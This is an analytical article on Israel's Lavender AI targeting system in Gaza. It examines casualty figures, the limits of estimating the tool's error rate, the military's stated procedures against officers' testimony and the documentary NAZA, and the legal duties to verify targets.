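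In its first response, the military did not dispute the figures and described the count as a complex process that drew on many intelligence sources. Three weeks later, after The Guardian asked about the same data, the military said it wanted to rephrase its response and called the figures incorrect, without saying which ones or giving others. It also said its assessments used bomb damage assessment and documents from the armed groups. That does not necessarily contradict Abraham's sources, who said the army had dropped bomb damage assessment only for junior men marked by AI.

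Earlier counts had been much looser. An official security source told +972 Magazine that at the start of the war the army relied on commanders saying "I killed five terrorists". An intelligence source who had accompanied ground forces said people were "promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death". A battalion in Rafah killed around 100 Palestinians and recorded them all as terrorists, although one of its officers testified that all but two were unarmed. Unarmed people can still belong to an armed group, but the battalion had apparently not established that those it killed were members of one.

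Nobody has said that such records went into Lavender's training data. If they had, the program would have learned to treat the habits of wrongly labelled victims as signs of militancy, and each mistake could have led to similar ones.

### Why 17 per cent is not Lavender's precision

Many reports of the database treat everyone outside the 17 per cent as a civilian. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn, for example, put civilians at about 83 per cent of the dead. Even if that is right, it does not show what share of the army's targets were civilians, because the 83 per cent would include both a man whom Lavender wrongly marked and a child who lived next door to a real fighter.

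A. gave Abraham the example of a Hamas operative at home with ten civilians. If a bomb killed all eleven, only 9 per cent of the dead would be fighters, even though the army had identified its target correctly.

If every strike kills its target and no other fighters, the relation is:

share of fighters among the dead = precision ÷ (1 + other people killed per strike)

Very different levels of precision can then give the same 17 per cent:

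| Targets who really were operatives | Other people killed per strike | Fighters among the dead |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 4.9 | 17 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 4.3 | 17 per cent |
| 51 per cent | 2 | 17 per cent |
| 17 per cent | 0 | 17 per cent |

The 53,000 deaths also come from 19 months of attacks of every kind, including attacks on buildings and shooting by ground troops. Abraham cites about 15,000 deaths in the first six weeks, when the army reportedly relied on Lavender most. That is 28 per cent of the total, and not all of those deaths came from attacks on targets Lavender selected. His sources said that by April 2024 the army had stopped generating junior targets en masse to bomb in their homes, partly because of American pressure.

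The share of fighters among the dead also depends on the period. The Guardian's *Civilians made up 15 of every 16 people killed by Israel* (2025) reports that, according to data from the conflict monitor Acled, about 6 per cent of those killed in the offensive that Israel renewed in March 2025 were fighters. A change like this could come from different weapons, different rules on civilian deaths or more shooting at people on the ground, without any change in how well Lavender identified operatives.

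The count of dead fighters is probably too low. It leaves out members of the two groups whom the army killed but could not identify by name, and people who fought without belonging to either group. The Health Ministry's total may also be too low, possibly by tens of thousands, so correcting both numbers could raise or lower the percentage.

### What the database can constrain

The 90 per cent figure implies that Lavender's list held 33,300 operatives, more than the prewar estimates for Hamas alone. That total is easier to believe because the database also includes 12,702 Islamic Jihad members. If the 47,653 names in the database are the full set of operatives, Lavender would have found 70 per cent of them.

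However, some of those operatives may have joined after Lavender made its list. US intelligence estimated that Hamas recruited 15,000 people during the war. If the database included all of them, only about 32,650 of its names would be left from before the war, fewer than the 33,300 that Lavender supposedly found. But Hamas would then have had only about 20,000 prewar fighters, well below the usual estimates, so the database probably does not include all the recruits. The 90 per cent figure is therefore possible, but similar totals do not establish that the two lists contain the same people.

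The number of deaths limits how many marked men the army could have killed at that level of precision. If strikes had killed 20,000 men on Lavender's list, and 90 per cent were operatives, 18,000 operatives would have died. That is twice as many as the database records for all attacks over 19 months. To stay within 8,900, the army could have killed at most about 9,900 marked men:

8,900 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 9,900

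B.'s statement that "we took out thousands of people" fits this limit. If the real number was much higher, either Lavender was less precise among the men killed or many dead operatives were missing from the database. The second is quite plausible, because the army had reportedly stopped checking who died in strikes on junior men.

### Testimony in NAZA and the evidence from single strikes

The 2026 documentary *NAZA* adds testimony about absent targets. Its directors wrote in +972 Magazine that in many cases the target turned out not to have been in the house. Screen Daily, a film trade publication, reports that interviewees also described bombing the wrong houses. Neither article gives a count of these cases or reports how often the army later discovered that a man it had killed was not an operative.

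Balmer (2026) reports in *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film* that officers in the film described how the army could bomb a house after overhearing "daddy's home" through a child's phone. The phrase is good evidence that a father has come home, but it doesn't indicate whether he belongs to an armed group.

According to Screen Daily, the film also refers to a "15% error rate" that the army considered acceptable. It is unclear whether this figure concerns Lavender at all and, if it does, whether it covers wrong labels, wrong addresses, absent targets or all three. It could be consistent with the earlier 90 per cent figure. If 10 per cent of the names were wrong, and about 6 per cent of the correctly identified men were somewhere else, about 15 per cent of strikes would not hit an operative.

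Individual strikes also do not show whether Lavender misidentified someone, because the people on the ground rarely know whom the army was targeting. The National reported on Ali, an IT technician who survived a strike on a rooftop where he was working on his laptop. A friend suggested that AI had flagged him for using encryption and spending long hours online. That is possible, but Ali had no way to find out whether Lavender had marked him.

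Mohsen Obeid lost his parents and three sisters when a bomb hit their building in May 2024, less than three minutes after two young men entered the floor below. A neighbour presumed the men were fighters. If so, the army may have identified its targets correctly and killed the family as bystanders.

In December 2023 a missile hit a currency exchange in Gaza City, killing the owner's brother, two employees and several bystanders. The owner, Ramy, later learned that another employee had been affiliated with Hamas, and concluded that Lavender and the Gospel had led the army to the shop. But the army was also targeting money changers it suspected of handling Hamas funds, so the business itself may have been the target.

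### Data that would give a real error rate

To measure how often Lavender was wrong, an investigator would need to link four kinds of records:

- every name the system marked, including the names of people the army never attacked;
- each person's score, with the date, the threshold and the version of the program;
- strike records that give the intended target, the address and the time;
- later identification of the dead by people who had not seen the scores and used evidence that Lavender had not.

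For the last of these, investigators could combine interviews with families and colleagues, hospital records and the armed groups' own membership lists. They would have to keep fighters separate from other Hamas employees and report how many people they could not classify.

Reporters have done part of this for another air war. The New York Times analysed US casualty assessments together to find patterns of failed intelligence, which military officials admitted they had not done. Its reporters also visited more than 100 places where strikes had killed or injured civilians and interviewed survivors. They needed the military's files as well, because survivors can describe who died but seldom know why the military attacked.

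An investigator who looked only at the dead could still get the wrong error rate for the list, because fighters may hide while civilians who do not know they are listed sleep at home. One of Abraham's sources said that targets sometimes went to sleep "underground". Suppose that Lavender marks 900 operatives and 100 other men, and that the army finds and kills 20 per cent of the operatives but 80 per cent of the others. The dead targets would then be 180 operatives and 80 other men. Operatives would make up 90 per cent of the list but only 69 per cent of the targets killed.

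The military could start checking for wrong identifications without visiting bomb sites, by comparing the names Lavender marked in October 2023 with the membership documents behind its own database. A missing name would not prove that a man was a civilian, because the documents may be incomplete. The comparison would have to leave out any documents Lavender had used, since a mention in Hamas files was reportedly one of the things that raised a person's score.

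## The military's account and its critics, 2024 to 2026

The Israel Defense Forces responded to Abraham's report in April 2024 with a statement to The Guardian, from which Elliott quotes. It said Lavender was "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". The IDF said the database gave analysts up-to-date information on the military operatives of terrorist organisations and was not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army could attack. It also denied using any AI system to identify operatives or predict whether a person was a terrorist.

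In June 2024 the military published a longer explanation of its rules, last updated on 19 October 2026. Much of it is compatible with the officers' testimony, because the military mostly describes what its rules require, while the officers describe what they did. The two accounts contradict each other on a few points.

### The rules in the June 2024 explanation

The IDF says that a standard operating procedure binds all its intelligence officers. In outline, the process works like this:

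1. A trained and authorised analyst identifies the target. Lavender may help the analyst find and connect information.
2. An authorised intelligence officer approves the target.
3. Specialists from other fields add their assessments.
4. An operational commander decides whether to strike. The officers who identified the target do not make this decision.
5. Staff take precautions and assess the expected harm to civilians for that particular strike.

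The IDF says that a person's presence in the Lavender database is not enough to identify him as a terrorist the army can target, and that its tools may never be the sole basis for choosing a target, "regardless of how accurate they are". It also says that staff regularly update the database and verify the data, although officers told Kingsley that such databases were sometimes out of date.

Human Rights Watch asks for much the same rule in *Gaza: Israeli Military's Digital Tools Risk Civilian Harm*, which says that no targeting decision should rest solely on a machine-learning tool's recommendation. The rule doesn't specify how much other evidence an officer needs. Read literally, it would allow an officer to rely on Lavender's output and the sound of a man's voice on the phone. The IDF's procedure clearly demands more, since the analyst must establish that the person belongs to an armed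 group or takes a direct part in hostilities.

The explanation states that an analyst must independently examine the basis and validity of each suggestion from the Gospel, the system that suggests buildings as targets. The passage on Lavender has no similar statement, perhaps because the IDF does not accept that Lavender makes suggestions about people.

The IDF also refers to the regulations "in force" and says it revises the procedure when necessary. Its explanation therefore doesn't show which rules applied in October 2023, when the army reportedly relaxed its two-source rule for Lavender's predictions.

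### *NAZA* and the military's replies

The film *NAZA*, whose title is a Hebrew military abbreviation for collateral damage, premiered at the Venice Film Festival on 10 September 2026. Yuval Abraham and Rachel Szor made it from interviews with 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, over three years. The directors wrote in +972 Magazine that the soldiers feared retaliation and agreed to speak only if the film concealed their identities.

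They also wrote that they had already published some of the testimony in investigations for +972 Magazine, Local Call and The Guardian. Some of the film's 24 witnesses may therefore be among the six officers in the Lavender report.

The IDF rejected the film's allegations on 11 September. It said nobody could verify who the witnesses were or whether they had served, and that some of their claims about strategy were beyond the knowledge of junior soldiers. It added that only human personnel select and approve strikes.

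Columbia Journalism Review's *Collateral Damage* (2026) cites a Haaretz report that the army had not opened an investigation because it had not yet seen the documentary *NAZA*. An unnamed military official criticized the film more fully on 24 September, according to i24NEWS's *IDF: 'NAZA' documentary misrepresents Gaza targeting process* (2026). The official relied on press coverage, the filmmakers' public statements, and accounts from people who had attended screenings, including a military representative. The military had watched the film by the time it replied in detail on 1 October, according to haOlam.de's *Nach Sichtung von „NAZA“* (2026).

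In that reply, which Ben Kimon reports point by point, the military said that AI "has never independently selected targets to strike". It said authorised intelligence officers identify targets, other professionals plan the strikes, and commanders decide. It also denied ever approving a strike expected to kill anything close to 500 civilians, which a witness in the film alleges it did. Shapiro (2026), in *NAZA used Gaza war evidence from staff not fully qualified to testify*, reports two further complaints, that the filmmakers did not put their allegations to the military before release and that they left out many of the planners, legal advisers and commanders involved in targeting.

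These complaints are reasonable. A planner or a military lawyer could have said whether anyone rejected targets that an intelligence officer had passed on, and outsiders cannot check the record of an anonymous witness. But the witnesses had reason to stay anonymous. After the premiere, Prime Minister Netanyahu said he planned a law to revoke the citizenship of anyone who defames Israeli soldiers, and mobs gathered outside the Szor family's home.

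The military's most detailed description of its own process also comes from an anonymous source, the official who spoke to i24NEWS. The official said that all the interviewees had served in the first stage of targeting, which is hard to reconcile with the military's earlier position that nobody could verify whether they had served. The reply of 1 October said more cautiously that the interviewees "usually" refer to early stages.

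### What the later stages could catch

The official described seven stages. If the early stages wrongly identify a man as an operative, some later stages offer a better chance than others of finding the mistake.

| Stage, as the official describes it | Could it reveal that the man is not an operative? |
|---|---|
| 1. Analysts gather and compare intelligence | Yes, if they examine the evidence about him |
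| 2. A separate intelligence officer verifies the material and decides whether to designate a target | Yes, on the same condition |
| 3. Planners choose the weapon, timing and desired effect | Unlikely, since they are working out how to strike him |
| 4. Military lawyers review the plan | Only if the file shows how weak the evidence is |
| 5. A commander weighs civilian harm against military advantage | Only if the file shows how weak the evidence is |
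| 6. Staff check new surveillance or intelligence before the strike | Sometimes, but it is more likely to show where he is and who is with him |
| 7. A separate unit reviews the outcome | Yes, but too late for him |

The official's argument is strongest on the number of civilian deaths. An analyst who saw a high estimate at the first stage could easily be wrong about how many people the army expected to kill, because planners may later have chosen a smaller weapon or waited until neighbours had left.

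Later review by lawyers and commanders does much less to check whether the target was an operative, because intelligence staff decide that in the first two stages. A lawyer who reads that a man belongs to the military wing will assess the strike as one on a fighter. Senior commanders reportedly could not tell whether an algorithm had recommended the target.

The second stage would counter much of Abraham's report if it took place as described, because another officer would have examined the evidence after someone like B. had passed on a name. None of Abraham's sources describes such a check for junior targets in the first weeks, and the military has not published even a redacted file from that period that shows one.

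Elliott doubts that the lawyers had time for theirs. The Israeli Air Force said it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of its campaign, or 36 an hour. Tal Mimran, an Israeli academic who defends the army's procedures, put the legal staff of the command responsible for Gaza at no more than about 50. Elliott estimates that perhaps ten of them were reviewing targets at any one time. That would have given each lawyer about 17 minutes per target:

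10 lawyers × 60 minutes ÷ 36 targets = 16.7 minutes

The army may have approved some of these targets before the war, and many were buildings. Cox, a former military lawyer who replied to Elliott's article, also argues that in a large war a lawyer cannot review every file and does not have to. That is a fair answer to Elliott's arithmetic, but if lawyers do not review every file, the fourth stage is a less dependable safeguard than the official's description suggests.

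### The two accounts, claim by claim

| What the officers said | What the military says | Could both be true? |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender scores almost everyone in Gaza for likely membership of an armed group | Lavender is a database. In April 2024 the IDF denied using AI to predict whether a person is a terrorist | Not in the ordinary sense of "predict" |
| The training team labelled civil defence workers as operatives | No answer on the training data | Yes |
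| A sample check found 90 per cent accuracy, and the army then approved wide use | No answer | The military has given no version of its own |
| Officers had to treat the output as an order | Lavender cannot be the sole basis for a target | Yes, if the army departed from its rules |
| B. spent twenty seconds on a name | An analyst must assess the available intelligence. The IDF gives no minimum time | Yes, if the army departed from its rules |
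| The army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant | Its directives never gave automatic authorisation for a fixed number | Perhaps |
| The army did not check who had died in strikes on junior militants | It assesses the aftermath of strikes and has reviewed hundreds of incidents | Yes, if the reviews covered other strikes |

The IDF's closest answer on the training data is its remark that analysts had already categorised the intelligence its tools use. In October 2026 the military added that its directives distinguish "military operatives" from "uninvolved civilians". Those directives govern strikes, and a data science team could have used a looser definition when it built a search tool. "Uninvolved" is also ambiguous, because a rescue worker on the Hamas government's payroll is a civilian in law, but an officer might well consider him involved with Hamas.

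The military has never publicly confirmed or denied the sample check. Utrecht University's summary of its researchers' media appearances attributes to "the Israeli intelligence services" a claim that they tested Lavender's accuracy once, early in the campaign, but the claim comes from Abraham's anonymous officers. An analyst has to know how often Lavender is wrong to decide how much weight to give it. The IDF avoids this question with the phrase "regardless of how accurate they are", which implies that a tool needs no particular error rate if it can never be the sole basis for a target.

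The IDF has given no figure for how long each approval took during the war. *The Use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the Law of Targeting* (Andersin, 2025) cites an Israeli military official who told Bloomberg in 2023, before the war, that work on a target which used to take hours now took minutes, "with a few more minutes for human review". That review is many times longer than the twenty seconds B. reported, but it suggests that the military considered a short human review normal even without the pressure of war.

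The official who spoke to i24NEWS said the two accounts of civilian deaths probably differed because the witness had mistaken an authorisation threshold for permission. Under such a rule, an officer who expects more than, say, 20 deaths must ask a higher commander, but strikes below 20 are not automatically approved. This explanation is plausible, since a junior officer could easily confuse the two. But if nobody looked closely at strikes below the limit, the threshold could also have worked as permission in practice.

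The military's seventh stage, the review after an attack, may also be consistent with the officers' accounts. The "hundreds of incidents" reviewed are few compared with the 15,000 targets the air force attacked in the first five weeks. Even 900 reviews, all from those weeks, would cover only 6 per cent of those targets. The military also says the assessments deal with "unintended civilian harm", so reviewers may have counted neighbours who were killed without checking whether the target himself was a civilian.

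### Whether the military predicts who is a terrorist

The clearest contradiction is between the IDF's denial in April 2024 and a February 2023 lecture by one of its own officers, Colonel Yoav. The tool he described ranked people by their similarity to known militants, which in machine learning is a prediction.

The tool in the lecture may not have been Lavender, but that would not make the denial true, because the denial covered any AI system the IDF used. The denial could be true if the military had stopped using the tool by April 2024, although nobody has said that it had.

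The IDF's denial that it uses a program that identifies operatives is easier to defend if "identify" is read narrowly. The IDF uses "target identification" for a decision that only an analyst can make, so by that definition a program that ranks a man near the top of a list has not identified him as an operative. The denial that the program tries to predict who is a militant is harder to defend, because ranking people by their resemblance to militants is an attempt to predict which of them are militants, whoever makes the decision afterwards.

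Andersin cites the June 2024 explanation for the same denial, but that denial does not appear in the version updated on 19 October 2026. The updated version denies that AI tools "autonomously select strike targets". This claim is much easier to defend than the earlier one, and few of the officers' statements conflict with it. B., for example, says he approved the names himself, though he knew little about them.

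The updated version also says that the tools do not generate new intelligence that an analyst could not otherwise reach. That may be true of each phone record or chat group, but a score is a new conclusion drawn from such records, and an analyst who read the same files might never have reached it.

### Elliott's reconciliation

Three weeks after Abraham's report, Elliott proposed a way to reconcile the two accounts. In his view, the military correctly describes what it designed the tools to do and how targeting is supposed to work, while the officers describe what happened during the war. Under wartime pressure, he suggested, a tool built to help analysts became a way to validate targets.

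This fits most of the table and B.'s recollection that officers checked more at first and then stopped. Ben Saul, the UN special rapporteur on human rights and counterterrorism, made a similar point in +972 Magazine, contrasting Israel's military lawyers and rules of engagement with its conduct in this war.

Cox objects that Elliott accepts anonymous testimony without enough caution. He says it is also reasonable to think that the military cares about the law and used technology to improve its targeting. Elliott calls his version a hypothesis and notes that the IDF had not explicitly denied the twenty-second review. The lack of a denial is weak evidence, since armies often decline to discuss how they work.

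A bigger problem for Elliott is that a gap between rules and practice cannot explain a disagreement about what the software does, such as whether Lavender gives people scores. It also cannot explain the training labels, which the team would have chosen before any hurried officer misused the results.

### Whether civilian harm follows from the design

Rainer Rehak and Taylor Kate Woodcock go further than Elliott, arguing in *Automating civilian harm*, a June 2026 conference paper, that using Lavender leads to systematic violations of international humanitarian law. They also explain the argument in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*. Rehak presented it at length in a talk in May, which is summarised in the Deutsche Vereinigung für Datenschutz's *Bericht* (2026).

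Lavender's score measures only resemblance to known militants, so some civilians will score above any threshold that catches many fighters. The army also set the threshold, chose to track men to their homes and decided how many civilians could die with them, so critics argue that the resulting deaths are not accidents. Rehak says that such errors are inherent in how these systems work, and that talk of "black box" AI distracts from the politicians, commanders and companies responsible.

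The argument is right that the army could foresee wrong identifications. If it knowingly accepted a 10 per cent error rate, it cannot call each wrongful death an unforeseeable mistake.

But every way of choosing targets makes some errors, even when careful analysts do all the work, so the certainty of some error does not by itself make a method unlawful. The harm also depends heavily on what happens after the scoring. Under the prewar two-source rule, the same scores might have led to very few wrong strikes. Rehak accepts that critics must judge the whole procedure, not only the software. His conclusion therefore depends on the officers' account of that procedure, much of which the military disputes.

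Rehak also thinks the movable threshold suggests that the army was filling quotas instead of looking for real threats. An army that believed it had missed many fighters might also lower the threshold, but B.'s testimony supports Rehak's reading, since the only reason B. gave for lowering it was a shortage of names.

His point about weapons is harder to answer. The officers said the army allowed fewer civilian deaths for junior targets than for senior ones, yet used cheaper and less precise bombs on them. A commander who mainly wanted to protect a junior militant's neighbours would have used the more precise bombs.

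In the summary of another talk, *AI as moral red herring in warfare*, Rehak (2026) makes the stronger claim that the actual goal of such systems is to produce civilian harm. The design cannot establish this, because the same program could serve an army that wanted to kill civilians, one that did not care, or one that badly overestimated the program's accuracy. To tell these cases apart, an investigator would need orders and testimony about why commanders chose their settings.

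### The argument from necessity

In *On the AI-Driven Targeting System in Gaza*, Neustein (2026) argues that Israel had little choice but to use Lavender. American forces in Afghanistan could spend months or years vetting a target, but Israel was trying to free more than 240 hostages while its allies pressed it to finish quickly. Neustein argues that human analysts could not cross-check phone logs, surveillance footage and facial recognition data fast enough to produce tens of thousands of targets within weeks, and that without Lavender the army would have given up on individual targets and flattened whole areas.

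Neustein defends Lavender but concedes most of what the military denies about it. Neustein calls automation the "only operational escape hatch" and describes Lavender as a database that turns intelligence into "actionable targets", while the IDF says the tool does not generate targets.

The hostages do not explain the choice of targets very well. Neustein says the aim was to damage Hamas's command structure quickly, but junior militants at home with their families were not part of that structure. The army also had more alternatives than Neustein allows. It could have attacked a shorter list of well-checked people, or used Lavender to decide whom analysts should investigate first. Human judgement can be biased, as Neustein says, but people who label training data can pass that bias on to the machine.

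The case for the technology in general is better. Verfassungsblog (2024) argues that existing law can deal with AI in war, and that a well-designed system could recognise protected civilian structures faster and more accurately than human officers. An army could similarly run a program over its list of targets to look for signs that someone was a nurse or a rescue worker, and stop a strike until an analyst had investigated. None of the officers describes Lavender being used this way.

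### The duty to verify and the benefit of the doubt

Two rules in the First Additional Protocol apply most directly to the decision to approve a name. Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, and Article 50 requires them to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt. Israel has not joined the Protocol, but in a 2006 judgment on targeted killings, its Supreme Court required thoroughly verified information about a person's identity and activity before an attack, and an independent investigation afterwards.

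Neither rule requires certainty. "Feasible" means what is practically possible in the circumstances, so a soldier under fire has to do less than an officer choosing which house to bomb that night. States also disagree about how much doubt is enough to protect a person. When Britain joined the Protocol, it said the presumption applied only where substantial doubt remained after an assessment of the available information.

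A population-wide score can contribute to this assessment, and a well-tested one might be more reliable than a frightened informant. Andersin objects that such systems find correlations and cannot establish causes. That is true, but it doesn't rule out using a score, because an analyst can judge whether a man is a fighter without knowing why he became one.

Andersin's other objections are stronger. A facial recognition match can confirm who a man is without showing whether the law allows an attack on him. If neither the analyst nor the commander can find out why the system selected him, they cannot tell whether it relied on something innocent, such as a second-hand phone. Andersin concludes that users must make their own legal assessment of each person and have enough time to verify the system's recommendations.

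The size of the population makes this more important. Andersin says a system that wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of 200,000 people would make 2,000 errors, but the correct figure is 200. In a population of 2.3 million, the same rate would still produce about 2,300 wrong names, and each of those people would be entitled to the benefit of the doubt.

The duty to verify depends on both the score and what else an officer could have checked. Suppose a man's score means there is a 90 per cent chance he is an operative, and ten minutes with his file would show whether he drives an ambulance. An officer who has ten minutes and does not open the file has not done everything feasible. Better accuracy would weaken this objection only if the remaining risk were so small that a further check would hardly ever save anyone.

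The approvals B. describes fall well short of that test, since at least some staff could reportedly open the information behind a prediction. In a shorter article published by the Lieber Institute, *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, Andersin says that merely checking whether a target is male cannot satisfy the law, even if officers do it only occasionally. That conclusion is sound if nobody else examined the evidence, which is in dispute because of the military's second stage.

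The presumption of civilian status is harder to apply to the program itself, because giving a civilian a score is not an attack, and an army may collect information about people it must not harm. The presumption matters once someone uses the score to approve a strike. An officer ordered to accept the program's output cannot give anyone the benefit of the doubt.

Another part of Article 57 may apply earlier, while a system is being trained. It requires armies to take "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations, a broader category than attacks. Andersin argues that this may oblige developers to seek representative training data. Lawyers have not settled whether building a database counts as a military operation. If it does, the training team owed civilians some care when it decided whom to label as an operative.
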